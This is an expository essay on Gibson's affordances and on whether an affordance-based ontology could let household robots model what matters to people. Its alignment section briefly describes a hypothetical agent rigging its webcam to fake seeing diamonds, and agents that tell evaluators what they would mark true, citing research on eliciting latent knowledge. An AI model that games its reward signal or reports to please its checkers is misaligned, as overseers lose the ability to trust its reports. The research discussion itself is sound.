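# Affordances as a basis for what artificial agents should model as meaningful to people

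## The question and the ideas it needs

An affordance is a possibility for action, or for benefit or harm, that an environment offers to a particular kind of agent. A knee-high ledge affords sitting to an adult, and a cliff edge affords falling. The American psychologist James J. Gibson wrote in *The Theory of Affordances*, a chapter of his 1979 book on vision, that he had made up the noun. Affordance became the central concept of ecological psychology, the approach he began with the psychologist Eleanor Gibson, which studies perception as a relation between an animal and its environment. Closer To Truth's *Gibson's Ecological Psychology* lists among its principles that perception and action are continuous, and that psychologists should study the organism and its surroundings as one unit. Ecological psychologists hold that affordances are the main things animals perceive. In an example from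 the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (OECS), a person who comes across a solid surface about 45 cm off the floor typically perceives somewhere to sit, and only later, if at all, perceives its measurements or recognizes it as a bench.

This idea is of practical interest to people who build artificial agents. A household robot needs a model of the household, and every model represents some kinds of things and ignores the rest. If people chiefly perceive and act on affordances, then a model of what the surroundings let people do might include what matters to them, without anyone having to list human concerns one by one. The question is whether this reasoning is correct.

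### Two senses of "ontology"

Philosophers use the word "ontology" for the study of what exists, which Smith (2001), in *Objects and Their Environments*, defines as covering the types of objects and relations in every realm of being. Computer scientists use the word more narrowly. For Chandrasekaran, Josephson and Benjamins, in *What Are Ontologies, and Why Do We Need Them?*, an ontology is a theory of the sorts of objects, properties and relations that are possible in a domain of knowledge. *Toward principles for the design of ontologies used for knowledge* defines a program's ontology as a set of terms, with definitions that people can read and formal axioms that limit how the program may use them. A neural network has no such list, but the distinctions its internal states track can be called its ontology in a looser sense. From here on, an agent's ontology means the kinds of objects, properties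 and relations that its model of the world contains.

An agent's model can leave out things that exist and include things that don't. These mismatches matter because the agent's goals and plans can refer only to what its model distinguishes. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner that divides a floor into free space and obstacles puts a table leg and a sleeping cat in the same category. However accurately it maps the floor, its model doesn't identify the cat, so the robot can't apply an instruction to be gentle with it.

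Smith's essay shows why a philosophical account of what exists gives engineers little guidance about what to include in a robot's model of the world. In his example, Elvis Presley could continue to exist although no physical part of him survived from the beginning of his life to the end, so a person is a unit that physics does not pick out. Smith wants to take such everyday units as seriously as physicists take theirs. Drawing on the ecological psychologists Gibson and Roger Barker, he adds settings such as a Friday class or the plumber's visit, which consist of people behaving in certain ways together with the chairs, pipes and paper they use. All these divisions of the world can be correct at once, so a designer still has to decide which ones a robot needs.

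### One kitchen, three descriptions

Suppose a home robot is tidying a kitchen while an adult makes tea and a toddler wanders about. A mug of fresh tea stands on the counter next to a ceramic urn that holds the ashes of the adult's mother. A step stool is on the floor, and a closed glass door leads to the garden.

| By physics | By name | By possible action |
|---|---|---|
| 350 g of glazed ceramic around 300 g of water at 85 °C | Mug of tea | Adult: lifting, drinking. Toddler: pulling over, being scalded |
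| Rigid horizontal surface 25 cm above the floor | Step stool | Adult: reaching the top shelf. Toddler: climbing to the counter, falling |
| Upright sheet of silicate glass, 6 mm thick, that passes most visible light | Door | Adult: looking out, opening, walking into it by mistake. Toddler: looking out, banging on it |
| 2 kg of glazed ceramic around 2.5 kg of mineral powder | Urn | Adult: lifting, opening, pouring out. Toddler: knocking over |

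The physical description includes everything that could move or break. A good enough simulation built on it would predict the toddler's fall from the stool. But the fall would be one of an enormous number of events, such as the tea cooling by a hundredth of a degree, and nothing in the physics marks it as the one to prevent. The mug and the urn are also physically similar, because they are made of similar materials.

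An object's name stays the same whoever is in the room. The stool is a stool for both the adult and the toddler. A robot that recognises stools and toddlers still needs further knowledge to recognise that the two together are a hazard.

Sorting objects by possible action produces different groups from both of these. The stool counts as two things, a way to reach a shelf and a way to climb up to hot tea. It also belongs with a chair, an open drawer and a sturdy box in the class of things this toddler can climb, whatever their names and materials. These classes depend on who is acting, and for a robot on wheels the stool is just an obstacle. *World Models and Predictive Coding for Cognitive and Developmental Robotics* (2023) makes this dependence central to the concept of affordance, since the same environment offers different actions to agents with different sensorimotor capabilities.

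The urn is the hardest object to fit in, because the adult cares about whose ashes it holds. If we sort objects by what hands can do with them, the urn belongs with the flour jar, and a robot that is clearing up might reasonably empty either.

### Finding what people care about in a machine's model

Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend, approached the problem of categories differently. *Ontology identification*, an undated tutorial written for Arbital, a website that explained alignment problems, defines the difficulty as loading a goal into an advanced agent whose representation of the world is likely to change in ways its developers did not foresee. A longer article of the same name works through an example.

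The example uses a deliberately precise goal, which is to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond, meaning carbon atoms covalently bound to four other carbon atoms. The agent has unlimited computing power and is a variant of AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable hypothesis about how its actions lead to its sensory inputs. Each hypothesis is a program whose output, such as a prediction of the next bits from a webcam, is the only part with a fixed meaning. The best program may contain a model of the world accurate to the atom, but there is no general rule for reading the amount of diamond out of it. Rewarding the agent for *seeing* diamonds doesn't help either, because it can then arrange for the webcam to show it pictures of them.

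One proposed fix is to choose the representation in advance. Every hypothesis is a universe of classical atoms, carbon is labelled type 6, and the agent counts type-6 atoms bound to exactly four others. But none of these hypotheses includes nuclei. When the agent finds evidence for nuclear physics, the simplest hypothesis that fits is a universe of classical atoms containing a huge computer that simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the webcam. The agent then tries to maximise diamond in that imagined outer universe rather than in ours. A sensible agent would have concluded that carbon had been nuclei with six protons all along. The article calls this the utility rebinding problem and reports no known candidate formula for it.

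According to the article, the trouble would probably start well before an agent discovers new physics, as soon as it finds a more efficient way to represent diamonds. The article also argues that rebinding involves value judgements. For example, an agent that has to redefine "person" in terms of brain regions and cognitive abilities implicitly decides whether a chimpanzee is one.

One approach it sketches is to confine the agent's hypotheses to a rich causal language of objects, relations and categories. The hope is that the best model would then contain "diamond" as a natural category, somewhere designers know how to look. An ontology of affordances can be read as a proposal for what such a language should contain for modeling kitchens and the people in them.

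The problem is still open at the end of 2026, though it is better defined. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), a thesis from the University of Tartu, had already argued that the name covers many problems of differing difficulty, including a group that comes from changes in how finely a model divides the world. The most precise recent result is about translating between models. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* gives a toy example in which Alice models a series of numbers as rolls of one biased die, while Bob models them with a large, complicated neural net. They agree on every bet, but the insides of their models have nothing obvious in common. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) worked out when one agent can still be sure that the hidden variables in its model are a function of the other's. Roughly, a hidden variable qualifies if knowing it makes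 separate parts of the data independent of each other, and if it can be recovered from each part alone. The die's bias nearly meets both conditions, because any large batch of rolls reveals it, and once it is known, one batch provides no more information about another. Whatever Bob's network uses to account for the connection between batches must therefore also determine the bias. Wentworth and Lorell also show that, without further constraints, no more general conditions guarantee a translation.

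It is less clear how much of what people care about meets these conditions. A commenter on the web version of *Natural Latents* points out that people often care about things that typical sensor readings do not determine, even approximately. The urn is an example, since a camera and a scale would give the same readings for a stranger's ashes. In a 2024 discussion under *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, one participant expects an AI's ontology to line up noticeably with the human one on the purely predictive aspects of the natural world, which is far from everything. The empirical work is also unfinished. The 2025 update of *The Plan*, a research agenda on such natural abstractions, still lists the remaining task of training networks with different architectures and datasets to see whether their representations converge.

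A model with the right categories may still not report its beliefs honestly. Training a system to do so, including about things its trainers cannot observe, is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct. They give the example of an AI weather reporter whose developers can check its answers about temperature, rainfall and wind, but have no instrument that records sunshine. One possible agent gives its own best guess about the sun, while another gives whatever answer the evaluators would mark as true. Both behave the same wherever the developers can check, so the feedback cannot distinguish them. The theorem does not show that dishonest agents are likely, and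 it does not rule out methods that examine the agent's internal workings. The case for affordances concerns which categories a robot has and does not address whether the robot reports its beliefs truthfully.

### The argument in five premises

The case for building an agent's ontology on affordances can be laid out as follows.

1. What matters to people in their surroundings is what those surroundings afford them.
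2. Affordances are facts that do not depend on anyone's opinion.
3. There is information by which an observer can detect them.
4. An artificial agent can detect affordances for people, whose bodies differ from its own.
5. It is possible to select the affordances worth modelling and to hold them in a finite model.

If all five are true, an artificial agent can find out what affordances people's surroundings offer them, and thereby acquire an ontology that contains what matters to them.

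Most of this wording comes from Gibson. He described perceiving an affordance as perceiving "a value-rich ecological object", which is close to premise 1. He insisted that an affordance stays the same when the observer's needs change, so the mug affords drinking to an adult who is not thirsty. This is part of what premise 2 requires, and it would allow a robot to be right or wrong about the kitchen instead of merely repeating its designers' views. For premise 3, he looked for information about affordances in the structure of light, and he thought the central question for his theory was whether that information is available. He also described a human version of premise 4, in which a child starts with what things afford her and must learn what they afford others. A robot has more to learn than the child because it has never had legs of the toddler's length or skin that tea could scald.

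Premise 5 comes from engineering and faces two difficulties. The first is that a typical situation holds thousands of affordances for a single perceiver, by the estimate in OECS, and most go unnoticed. The second is that affordances are hard to classify. Ortmann and Kuhn open *Affordances as Qualities* with the remark that affordances "elude ontology", partly because they involve potential actions and are neither objects nor properties. Engineers try to write them down anyway. *Agent-Exploitation Affordances* (2026) treats them as relations between an agent's capabilities and the dispositions of the things around it, and acknowledges that representing them goes against most ecological psychology, in which internal representations play little part.

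Without premise 1, the robot could have a perfect list of what people can do with the urn and still empty the urn. Without premise 4, it would know only what robots can do in the kitchen. Without premise 5, it would never finish the list.

No published work seems to defend all five together; they come from psychology, philosophy, robotics and knowledge representation. The nearest forerunner is Scheider, Janowicz and Kuhn's 2009 paper *Grounding Geographic Categories in the Meaningful Environment*, which aimed to give words such as "lake" the same meaning in geographic databases from different countries. They saw no sense in having Romanian hydrologists anchor their terms in British geography. Instead, they anchored the basic terms in what Gibson thought any human observer could perceive, such as where a body can move and where it must stop, and applied the resulting formal theory to water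 depth. Premise 4 did not come up because the people exchanging the data all had human bodies.

*Constituting What Counts*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, is the recent work closest in its concerns, but it takes a nearly opposite position. It argues that humans and AI systems each build their own picture of a scene from their own standpoint, and that these pictures do not automatically align, so asking whether a model can learn the right ontology is the wrong question. It proposes that people decide what the lasting things in a scene are and machines infer the events that involve them. It justifies this division by appeal to accountability and people's situation in the world, and does not claim that machines are incapable of more. The affordance argument, by contrast, implies that the robot could work out a good part of the ontology for itself, because what the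 stool affords the toddler is a fact the robot can discover.

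## What Gibson meant by an affordance

Gibson used "affordances" to mean what an environment offers an animal, "either for good or ill". He wanted a word that refers to the environment and the animal together, and he thought no existing term did. The word predates the 1979 chapter, appearing in the table of contents of Gibson's 1966 book *The Senses Considered as Perceptual Systems*, which lists a passage on learning the affordances of objects.

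We have to look to Gibson's examples for a way to tell whether a particular thing affords a particular action, because his definition doesn't give one.

### A seat and two cubes

Gibson starts with the affordance of support. A surface supports an animal if it is nearly horizontal, nearly flat, extended enough for the animal's size and rigid enough for its weight. The surface of a pond is rigid enough for a water bug but not for a person. A surface that meets all four conditions and is also knee-high affords sitting, whether it is a ledge, a couch or a box, and regardless of its colour and texture.

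Most of these properties can be measured in centimetres and degrees, but whether the surface is a seat also depends on the sitter's body. A step stool 25 cm high is roughly knee-high for a toddler and far too low for an adult. The relevant measurements are therefore ratios, such as the height of the surface divided by the height of the sitter's knee. Gibson adds that the properties form a unit only in relation to the animal's posture and behaviour. Physics gives no reason to group "horizontal", "rigid" and "45 cm high" in one category, but together they describe a surface a person can sit on. Affordances appeal to designers of robot ontologies because the action determines which physical properties belong together.

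To grasp an object with one hand, a person needs two opposite surfaces separated by a distance *w* that is less than the hand's span *s*. Gibson writes that a five-inch cube can be grasped but a ten-inch cube cannot, so an object that large needs a handle. He evidently has an adult in mind, since a child with a four-inch span could grasp neither cube.

These tests are crude. McGrenere and Ho (2000), in *Affordances*, point out that Gibson treats an affordance as either present or absent, so a stair that someone can climb only with great difficulty counts the same as an easy one. A robot watching a toddler would need to distinguish the two. The five conditions for a seat are also incomplete. Koutamanis (2025), in *The Case for Design Affordances*, observes that a chair stacked with books no longer affords sitting, although the seat underneath is as flat, rigid and knee-high as before. A low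 wood stove meets all five conditions even when it is burning and too hot to sit on. Gibson gives no rule for deciding when a list of conditions is complete, so an engineer programming a robot to recognize seats has to keep adding exceptions or get the robot to learn them.

### An inventory of the environment

An ontology needs more than seats and graspable cubes. In *The Meaningful Environment*, another chapter of the 1979 book, Gibson proposed a general vocabulary for the surroundings of animals. He begins by claiming that the world of ecology consists of meaningful things and the world of physics does not. The psychologist William Mace, who knew Gibson, describes this part of the system as a theory of what there is to be perceived, "that is, an ontology" (Mace, in *James J. Gibson's Ecological Approach*). Its main categories are below, with examples from a kitchen.

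| Category | What distinguishes it | In a kitchen | Some of what it affords |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | Animals live and move in it | Air | Breathing, moving, seeing |
| Substance | It has no countable units | Water, clay | Drinking, pouring, moulding |
| Surface | It separates a substance from the medium | Floor, countertop | Support, collision |
| Detached object | The medium surrounds it completely, so it can move without breaking | Mug, stool | Carrying, throwing |
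| Attached object | Its substance is continuous with another surface | Built-in counter | Holding on, bumping into |
| Enclosure | Its surfaces surround some of the medium | Cupboard, the room itself | Shelter, concealment |
| Place | It is a region inside larger regions, often without sharp boundaries | The corner by the stove | Warmth, danger |
| Animals and people | They are detached objects that move spontaneously | Toddler, adult | Play, care, fighting, conversation |

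Gibson used "object" to mean a persisting piece of substance with a closed or nearly closed surface. This is much narrower than the philosophical sense, which he considered so inclusive as to be almost undefinable. In the unpublished 1971 manuscript *On the Distinction between Objects and Substances*, he distinguished "a stone", which is an object, from "stone", which is a substance. Some things fit none of the main categories. He said a fire is hardly an object and not a substance, and classed it as an event, with a beginning and an end.

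Gibson defines his terms for terrain relative to the size of an animal's body, whereas most definitions in the table don't refer to body size. An obstacle is an animal-sized object that affords collision. A step and a brink are both places where the ground drops away, and they differ only in how large the drop is relative to the animal. This suggests that a household robot could map surfaces and objects once for everyone, then work out the obstacles, steps and brinks separately for each person. For example, the edge of a countertop is a more serious brink for a toddler who has climbed onto it than for an adult.

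The division isn't exact, because even the general categories depend a little on the animal or person in question. The medium is air for people but water for fish. A tree is an attached object for animals that walk around it, but Gibson allows that it is a detached object for someone who considers it as a whole plant, with its roots between particles of soil. Within one household, though, these variations would rarely matter.

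The larger weakness is what the inventory omits. Gibson thought other people provide the richest affordances, since "behavior affords behavior". For example, what a buyer affords a seller is inseparable from what the seller affords the buyer. Yet he admits that his brief description does not begin to do justice to this. Abstract things are missing altogether. Mace recalls that after a seminar with philosophers, Gibson wondered aloud how his theory applied to a concept like the integral, and Mace is not aware that he ever began to work out an answer. The inventory would list the urn with the mother's ashes as a hollow detached object containing a substance. If her name were engraved on it, the lettering would count as a display, Gibson's term for a surface that someone has shaped to give information about more than itself. The inventory would still have no category for the adult's tie to the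 dead woman.

### Niches, benefits and injuries

Ecologists distinguish an animal's habitat, which is where it lives, from its niche, which is closer to how it lives. Gibson proposed that a niche is a set of affordances. A niche implies a certain kind of animal, and vice versa. In Gibson's account, people have spent thousands of years altering their environment to change what it affords them. They cut stairs into slopes to make climbing easier, built walls to keep enemies out, and added doors so that they could get in and out themselves.

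However, a niche is defined for a kind of animal, and whether something can serve as a seat also depends on the size of the individual's body. A robot that modeled only the human niche would include the fact that people can use stairs and cups in its model. It would miss the fact that a particular toddler can't reach the counter until somebody leaves a stool beside it.

Affordances can also be harmful. A knife affords cutting if you handle it one way and being cut if you handle it another. A cliff edge affords both walking along and falling off. Some substances afford nutrition and others poisoning, and a graspable metal object affords an electric shock if it carries a current. Another person can give caresses or blows, and Gibson remarks that it isn't always easy to perceive which to expect. Being poisoned isn't an action, so affordances in his sense include more than the things an agent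 can do.

Gibson warned that "beneficial" and "injurious" are slippery terms and wanted to tie them to biological and behavioural facts. Whether a berry nourishes or poisons you is a separate matter from whether you enjoy eating it. This makes it easier to argue that affordances are independent of opinion, as premise 2 requires, but it makes premise 1 harder to defend, because people care about many things that neither nourish nor injure them. Emptying the urn, for example, would injure no one's body, so it probably wouldn't be a harm by Gibson's biological standard.

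### Perceiving without classifying

Gibson challenges conventional ontologies most directly when he claims that perceiving an affordance is not the same as classifying an object. A stone can be a missile, a paperweight, a bookend, a hammer or the bob of a pendulum, and none of these uses excludes the others. He cites the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's observation that the things we call by one name often have no common defining features, only a "family resemblance". Gibson concludes that if you know what you can do with the stone, you can call it whatever you please.

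A robot whose model is a list of object classes would label an upside-down bucket by the counter "bucket" and retrieve the fact that people carry water in buckets. It would miss that a toddler can climb on it. The designer could add a class of "climbable things", but its members would differ for every person in the house, and the bucket would have to belong to both classes. A better design would replace the function that takes an object and returns a label with one that takes an object, a person and an action, and returns whether that person can do that action with the object. The robot could then recognise the hazard without having a label for the bucket.

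But Gibson's own examples show that such a robot couldn't discard its object classes entirely. He mentions people who mistake poison ivy for ivy and acid for water. The danger depends on the kind of plant or liquid, which size and shape do little to reveal. He also writes that people perceive what a postbox affords when they identify it as a postbox, which sounds a lot like classifying it. A slot in a metal box affords sending letters only because of a convention. The argument from the stone is strongest for uses that depend on size, shape, weight and rigidity.

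### The dispute with Koffka over the postbox

Gibson took from Gestalt psychology the idea that we see meanings in things. Gestalt psychologists held that people experience organised wholes rather than sums of separate sensations. Kurt Koffka, one of their leaders, wrote in 1935 that a fruit says "Eat me" and that a handle "wants to be grasped". He called this quality demand character. Kurt Lewin had a similar concept, which translators rendered first as "invitation character" and later as "valence". Lewin thought valences had forces that pushed a person towards an object or away from it, and that these forces could be drawn as arrows.

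Gibson named Koffka among his greatest intellectual debts in the preface to his 1966 book. According to a biographical memoir from the National Academy of Sciences (2024), he was exposed to Koffka and another Gestalt psychologist, Fritz Heider, from 1928 to 1941. He never accepted their theory, but the memoir places his mature approach at least as close to Koffka's, in several important respects, as to that of his teacher, E. B. Holt.

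Gibson and Koffka disagreed about what happens to an object's meaning when a person no longer needs the object. Koffka argued that a postbox has a demand character only for someone who needs to mail a letter. The physical box doesn't change when that need comes or goes, so the demand character can't be one of its physical properties. Koffka therefore assigned it to a second postbox, the one in the person's experience.

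Gibson replied that there is only one postbox, and that it affords mailing letters to anyone who can write them and lives where there is a postal service, whether or not she has a letter with her. She may feel a special attraction to the box when she has a letter, but that attraction is temporary and separate from the affordance. As evidence, he pointed out that everyone over the age of six knows what a postbox is for and where the nearest one is, even when it's out of sight.

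On Gibson's account, an affordance depends on a person's abilities and surroundings rather than her current needs. A postbox would stop affording letter-mailing to someone if she lost the ability to write or the postal service closed, but not if she merely had nothing to send. Affordances also depend on the kind of animal. In an example from OECS, an apple affords eating to most people but not to cats.

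Gibson's distinction gives a robot a stable property of the box to record. But his reply doesn't explain the attraction, which the robot must also take into account to predict where she will walk next. Ecological psychologists later reintroduced the attraction under the name "invitations".

### What designers mean by the word

In design, the word "affordance" often means something other than what Gibson meant. Donald Norman introduced it to designers in his 1988 book *The Psychology of Everyday Things*. In the passages that McGrenere and Ho quote, he applied it to the "perceived and actual properties" of a thing and said that affordances result from mental interpretation, based on past knowledge and experience. McGrenere and Ho illustrate the difference with a door that has neither a handle nor a push plate. The door affords opening in Gibson's sense to anyone who can open it, but it has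 no such affordance in Norman's original sense until something about it shows people which way it moves.

Norman had argued with Gibson at length and came to appreciate the concept of affordances, but he did not accept the theory of perception behind it. In *Affordance, Conventions, and Design*, Norman (1999) conceded that he should have written "perceived affordances" throughout his book. By then designers were claiming to "put an affordance" on a screen whenever they drew an icon. Norman objected that a user with a mouse can already click on every pixel. The icon shows where a click will do something useful, and users understand it because they have learned the convention.

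OECS places Norman's perceived affordance closer to the Gestalt demand character than to Gibson's affordance. Perceived affordance and demand character both depend on the perceiver's mind, but Koffka's demand character varies with what a person needs, and Norman's perceived affordance with what they know. A woman with no letter to post could therefore still perceive, in Norman's sense, that the postbox is for posting.

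Gaver (1991), in *Technology Affordances*, kept Gibson's meaning and treated the information about an affordance as a separate matter. This gives four combinations.

| | Information suggests the action | No information suggests it |
|---|---|---|
| **The affordance exists** | Perceptible affordance: a vertical handle on a door that pulls open | Hidden affordance: falling into a pit under a layer of brush |
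| **The affordance does not exist** | False affordance: the same handle when the door is locked | Correct rejection: nobody tries to walk through a solid wall |

McGrenere and Ho find the term "false affordance" problematic. By Gibson's definition, the locked door doesn't afford opening, and the false information about it is what he called misinformation. Gaver also noticed that some information becomes available only through action. A lever handle looks graspable, but a person may have to grasp it and press down to discover that it turns.

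Both halves of Gaver's scheme are useful to a robot in the kitchen. Whether the toddler can climb the stool and fall depends on the stool and her body, but how the stool looks to her also affects whether she will try. A robot that didn't distinguish the two would overlook dangers she hasn't noticed yet, or would treat a locked cupboard as a danger because it looks easy to open.

Both meanings are still in use. McGrenere and Ho reviewed nineteen papers on human-computer interaction and found that eight followed Gibson, six followed Norman's original usage and five followed neither. A quarter of a century later, Koutamanis reports that there is still no universally accepted definition.

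### A property or a relation?

Some of the disagreement comes from Gibson's wording. Early in the chapter he calls affordances "in a sense objective, real, and physical", but in the summary he calls them "neither physical nor phenomenal". In between, he describes them as properties of things "taken with reference to an observer" and says that an affordance "points both ways", to the environment and to the observer.

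These phrases can be read in two ways. On the first reading, being climbable by toddlers is a property of the stool, which it would have even if there were no toddlers, just as a glass is breakable even if nobody ever drops it. On the second, climbability is a relation between the stool and a toddler, which requires both to exist. Gibson's remarks about niches can support either reading. He writes that the environment, with its unlimited possibilities, existed before there were animals, and that some niches may still be unoccupied, which fits the first reading. He also writes that a niche implies a kind of animal, which fits the second.

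Mace takes the relational side and compares affordances to the edges we see when one object hides another. When a cupboard hides part of a wall, the edge at which the wall disappears from view depends on where the viewer stands. Without a point of view there is no such edge, but nothing about it is mental, and anyone standing in the same spot would find it in the same place. Mace argues that affordances depend on the animal's size and abilities in the same way. This is a good answer to the suspicion that whatever is relative to an observer must be subjective, but it doesn't settle whether an affordance can exist before the animal does.

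The noun "affordance" is also ambiguous, and Gibson shifts between two senses of it. Natsoulas, in *To see things is to perceive what they afford*, distinguishes a thing's affordance properties from what it affords an animal because of them. The stool's height and rigidity are among the properties that make it climbable, while climbing is what it affords the toddler.

Later theorists developed both the property reading and the relational one. For an engineer, the choice affects where a robot stores the information. If climbability is a property, the robot can list the stool as "climbable by anyone with legs at least this long", and the entry stays correct as the toddler grows. If it is a relation, the robot stores a fact about this stool and this child, and has to recheck it every few months.

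## What kind of thing an affordance is, and whether it is real

Gibson left it unclear whether an affordance is a property of a thing or a relation between a thing and an animal. Later theorists have proposed at least six definitions more exact than his, but they haven't agreed on any of them. In *Neural Mechanisms of Organism-Dependent Affordances*, Borowiecki (2025) quotes the specialists Baggs and Chemero, who remarked in 2019 that "no one knows what affordances are anymore".

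The dispute matters for premise 2 because what affordances are could determine whether they depend on anyone's opinion. Four cases show how the definitions differ.

- A fruit ripens before any animal exists that could digest it. Is it already edible?
- A healthy adult trips on an ordinary staircase. Did the stairs afford climbing?
- Two people look at the same pint of beer. Do they see one affordance or two?
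- A toddler can climb the step stool and her baby brother can't. Is the stool climbable?

### Dispositions of things

In 1992 the psychologist Michael Turvey defined affordances as dispositions of things in the environment. A disposition is a property that a thing can have without showing it. Salt is soluble even when dry, but shows this only when it is put in water. In Turvey's account dispositions come in pairs, so the salt's solubility goes with the water's capacity to dissolve it. An affordance is paired with an animal's ability, which Turvey called an "effectivity".

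Şahin, Çakmak and colleagues (2007), in *To afford or not to afford*, reproduce his formula. Let $X$ be a staircase with the property $p$, and let $Z$ be a person with the property $q$. Joining them, which Turvey writes as the function $j$, gives a combined system:

$$W_{pq} = j(X_p, Z_q)$$

A property $p$ of the staircase is an affordance, and a property $q$ of the person is the matching ability, if and only if there is a third property $r$ such that the combined system of person and staircase has $r$ but neither $p$ nor $q$, and neither the staircase nor the person has $r$ alone. In this example $r$ is climbing. A staircase by itself isn't climbing, and neither is a person standing in a field. Requiring that the combined system lack $p$ and $q$ keeps the properties of the parts separate from those of the whole, since the staircase is climbable but the combined system is not.

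Turvey therefore places the affordance in the staircase. But he also assumes that a disposition exists only if something has the partner disposition. The philosopher Barbara Vetter, in *Perceiving Potentiality*, points out that on this assumption nothing would be soluble in water if there were no water. By the same logic, the fruit isn't edible until some animal can digest it. Any such animal is enough, so the two people looking at the pint see the same affordance.

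Andrea Scarantino's 2003 definition ties each affordance to a particular organism. Roughly, a thing affords an outcome to an organism at a given time if, under normal background conditions, certain triggering circumstances would bring about the outcome with some probability. For the stool and the toddler, the background conditions might include a dry floor, the trigger would be her attempt to climb, and the outcome would be that she ends up standing on top. Because the definition requires only some probability, the stool can afford climbing even if she sometimes slips. The definition covers things that happen to an organism as well as things it does, so a mug of hot tea can afford scalding. A drawback is that the number of affordances grows with the number of people, since the pint has a separate affordance for each drinker, which no longer exists once that drinker is gone.

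Both definitions leave unclear what makes a fruit edible if no animal ever eats it. De Pinedo García (2020), in *Ecological Psychology and Enactivism*, explains why we can't answer by pointing to the fruit being eaten. An acorn is edible for a pig only until the pig eats it, and many affordances are never acted on. We could point to the *type* of event instead, but perhaps no event of that type has ever happened. The philosopher Matthew Tugby argued that the best candidates for such types are Platonic universals, abstract entities that exist even if nothing has ever exemplified them. Psychologists who want affordances to belong to the natural world find this hard to accept.

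Heras-Escribano (2019), in *The Ontology of Affordances*, keeps the idea that affordances are dispositions. He avoids Platonic universals by borrowing from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who held that a statement about a disposition is an "inference ticket". Calling the stool climbable for the toddler licenses the inference that she could climb it if she tried. The statement can be true or false, but it doesn't name an extra entity in the stool. Sepúlveda-Pedro (2021), in *In the Pursuit of an Ecological and Enactive Theory of Affordances*, calls this a modest but helpful claim. It is enough for an engineer, because the robot needs correct inferences about what the toddler could do.

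### Resources that come before their users

Edward Reed, an ecological psychologist, wanted affordances to help explain evolution. In a 1996 book he described them as resources that are "available to come into relationship with animals, but this need not happen". If edible fruit gave an advantage to animals that evolved the means to digest it, the fruit was edible before those animals evolved. Its edibility can't explain how they evolved if fruit is defined as edible only once an animal can eat it.

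Reed's position is less clear than this suggests, because elsewhere in the book he ties affordances to a given population of animals. This is also a problem for the household robot, because a population includes everyone from newborns to mountaineers, but the robot needs to know about one child this month.

Heras-Escribano follows Reed in tracing the link between animals and affordances to natural selection. Sepúlveda-Pedro objects that this neglects development, since each organism acquires its body and skills in its own circumstances. The objection seems right for kitchens, because evolution helps to explain why children climb but doesn't determine whether a particular toddler can get up a particular stool.

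### Animal and environment as one system

In *Affordances as Properties of the Animal-Environment System*, Thomas Stoffregen (2003) proposed that affordances are emergent properties of the animal and environment together, not properties of the environment. He argued that if a staircase has the property of being climbable by animals with legs of a certain length, someone who perceives this property still has to work out whether her own legs are long enough. But Gibson held that people perceive what they can do without working it out.

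Stoffregen's formula starts from the same staircase and person. The relation between their properties, written $p/q$, defines a higher-order property $h$. An example is the height of a step divided by the length of a leg. The property $h$ is an affordance of the combined system if and only if the system has $h$ and neither the staircase nor the person has it alone. It is present before anyone starts to climb, whereas Turvey's $r$ is the climbing itself.

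The definition no longer mentions climbing. Borowiecki reports Alex Kirlik's complaint that it has no substantive link to the idea of an opportunity for action. As written, the definition would count the height of a step divided by the width of the climber's ears as an affordance, because that ratio also belongs to the system and to neither part alone.

Chemero, a philosopher of cognitive science, put the action back in. In 2003 he proposed that affordances are relations, with the general form Affords-φ(environment, organism), where φ is a behaviour. He then specified which aspects of the environment and organism he meant:

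Affords-φ(feature, ability)

For the stool, this becomes Affords-climbing(the stool's height and firmness, the toddler's ability to climb). Şahin and colleagues stress that an ability is a functional capacity that the species evolved or the individual developed, not just a measurement such as leg length. Two people with legs of the same length can differ in balance, strength and practice, and a staircase doesn't afford climbing to someone who can't lift their legs.

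The table applies all six definitions to the four cases. Where a theorist didn't discuss a case, the entry gives what the definition implies.

| Definition | Fruit before any eater | Climber who trips | Two people, one pint | Stool, toddler and baby |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turvey: disposition with an existing partner | Not edible yet | Conditions must have been unsuitable | One affordance | Climbable, because somebody has the ability |
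| Scarantino: disposition towards one organism | Not edible yet | Stairs afford climbing with a probability below 1 | Two | Has a disposition towards the toddler only |
| Heras-Escribano: inference ticket | Edible, if we can soundly infer that a suitable animal could eat it | Stairs afford climbing; she made an error in acting | One description that supports inferences about both | The inference holds for the toddler only |
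| Reed: resource | Edible | Stairs are still a resource for people | One | A resource for the population |
| Stoffregen: system property | No system yet, so not edible | Stairs and person still have the property | Two systems | Only the toddler and stool have the property |
| Chemero: relation | No ability to relate it to, so not edible | Abilities sometimes fail | Two relations | The relation holds for the toddler only |

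The theorists disagree most about the fruit and the pint. Chemero counted two affordances in the pint because he thought that if direct perception puts people in touch with the affordance itself, and we both perceive the same one, then nothing distinguishes my perception from yours. Turvey's definition fits better with the ordinary thought that we both see the same drinkable beer. But neither position changes who can drink it, and no theorist in the table denies that the toddler can climb the stool and the baby can't.

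Vetter uses this agreement to argue that the dispute is partly about words. She compares affordances with a key's power to open a door. The key's shape gives it the power to open any door with a matching lock, even if no such door exists. The key and a particular door also jointly have the potential for the key to open that door. Finally, the key has the power to open that particular door, and it would lose this power if a locksmith changed the lock, even though the key itself stayed the same.

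The fruit likewise has a chemical make-up that would feed any animal with a suitable gut, so to that extent it is edible before any animals exist. Once such an animal evolves, the animal and the fruit jointly have the potential for the animal to eat the fruit, and the fruit also becomes edible for that animal. Vetter suggests accepting that all of these properties exist and treating the choice of which to call an "affordance" as a matter of wording.

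Her proposal also helps with the chair under a stack of books. A glass in bubble wrap is still fragile because its fragility depends on its material, not the wrapping. In the same way, the chair keeps its capacity to support a sitter even though no one can sit on it until the books are moved. A robot could store this lasting capacity separately from what someone can do with the chair now, and could then identify moving the books as a way to provide a seat.

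### Does the world contain meanings?

Critics of affordance realism, the view that affordances exist whether or not anyone perceives, wants or believes in them, have several lines of attack. One begins with Gibson's own description of affordances as meaningful and value-rich:

1. If affordances are real, then the world contains meanings.
2. The world contains only what physics describes, and physics doesn't describe meanings.
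3. So affordances are not in the world, and minds must add them.

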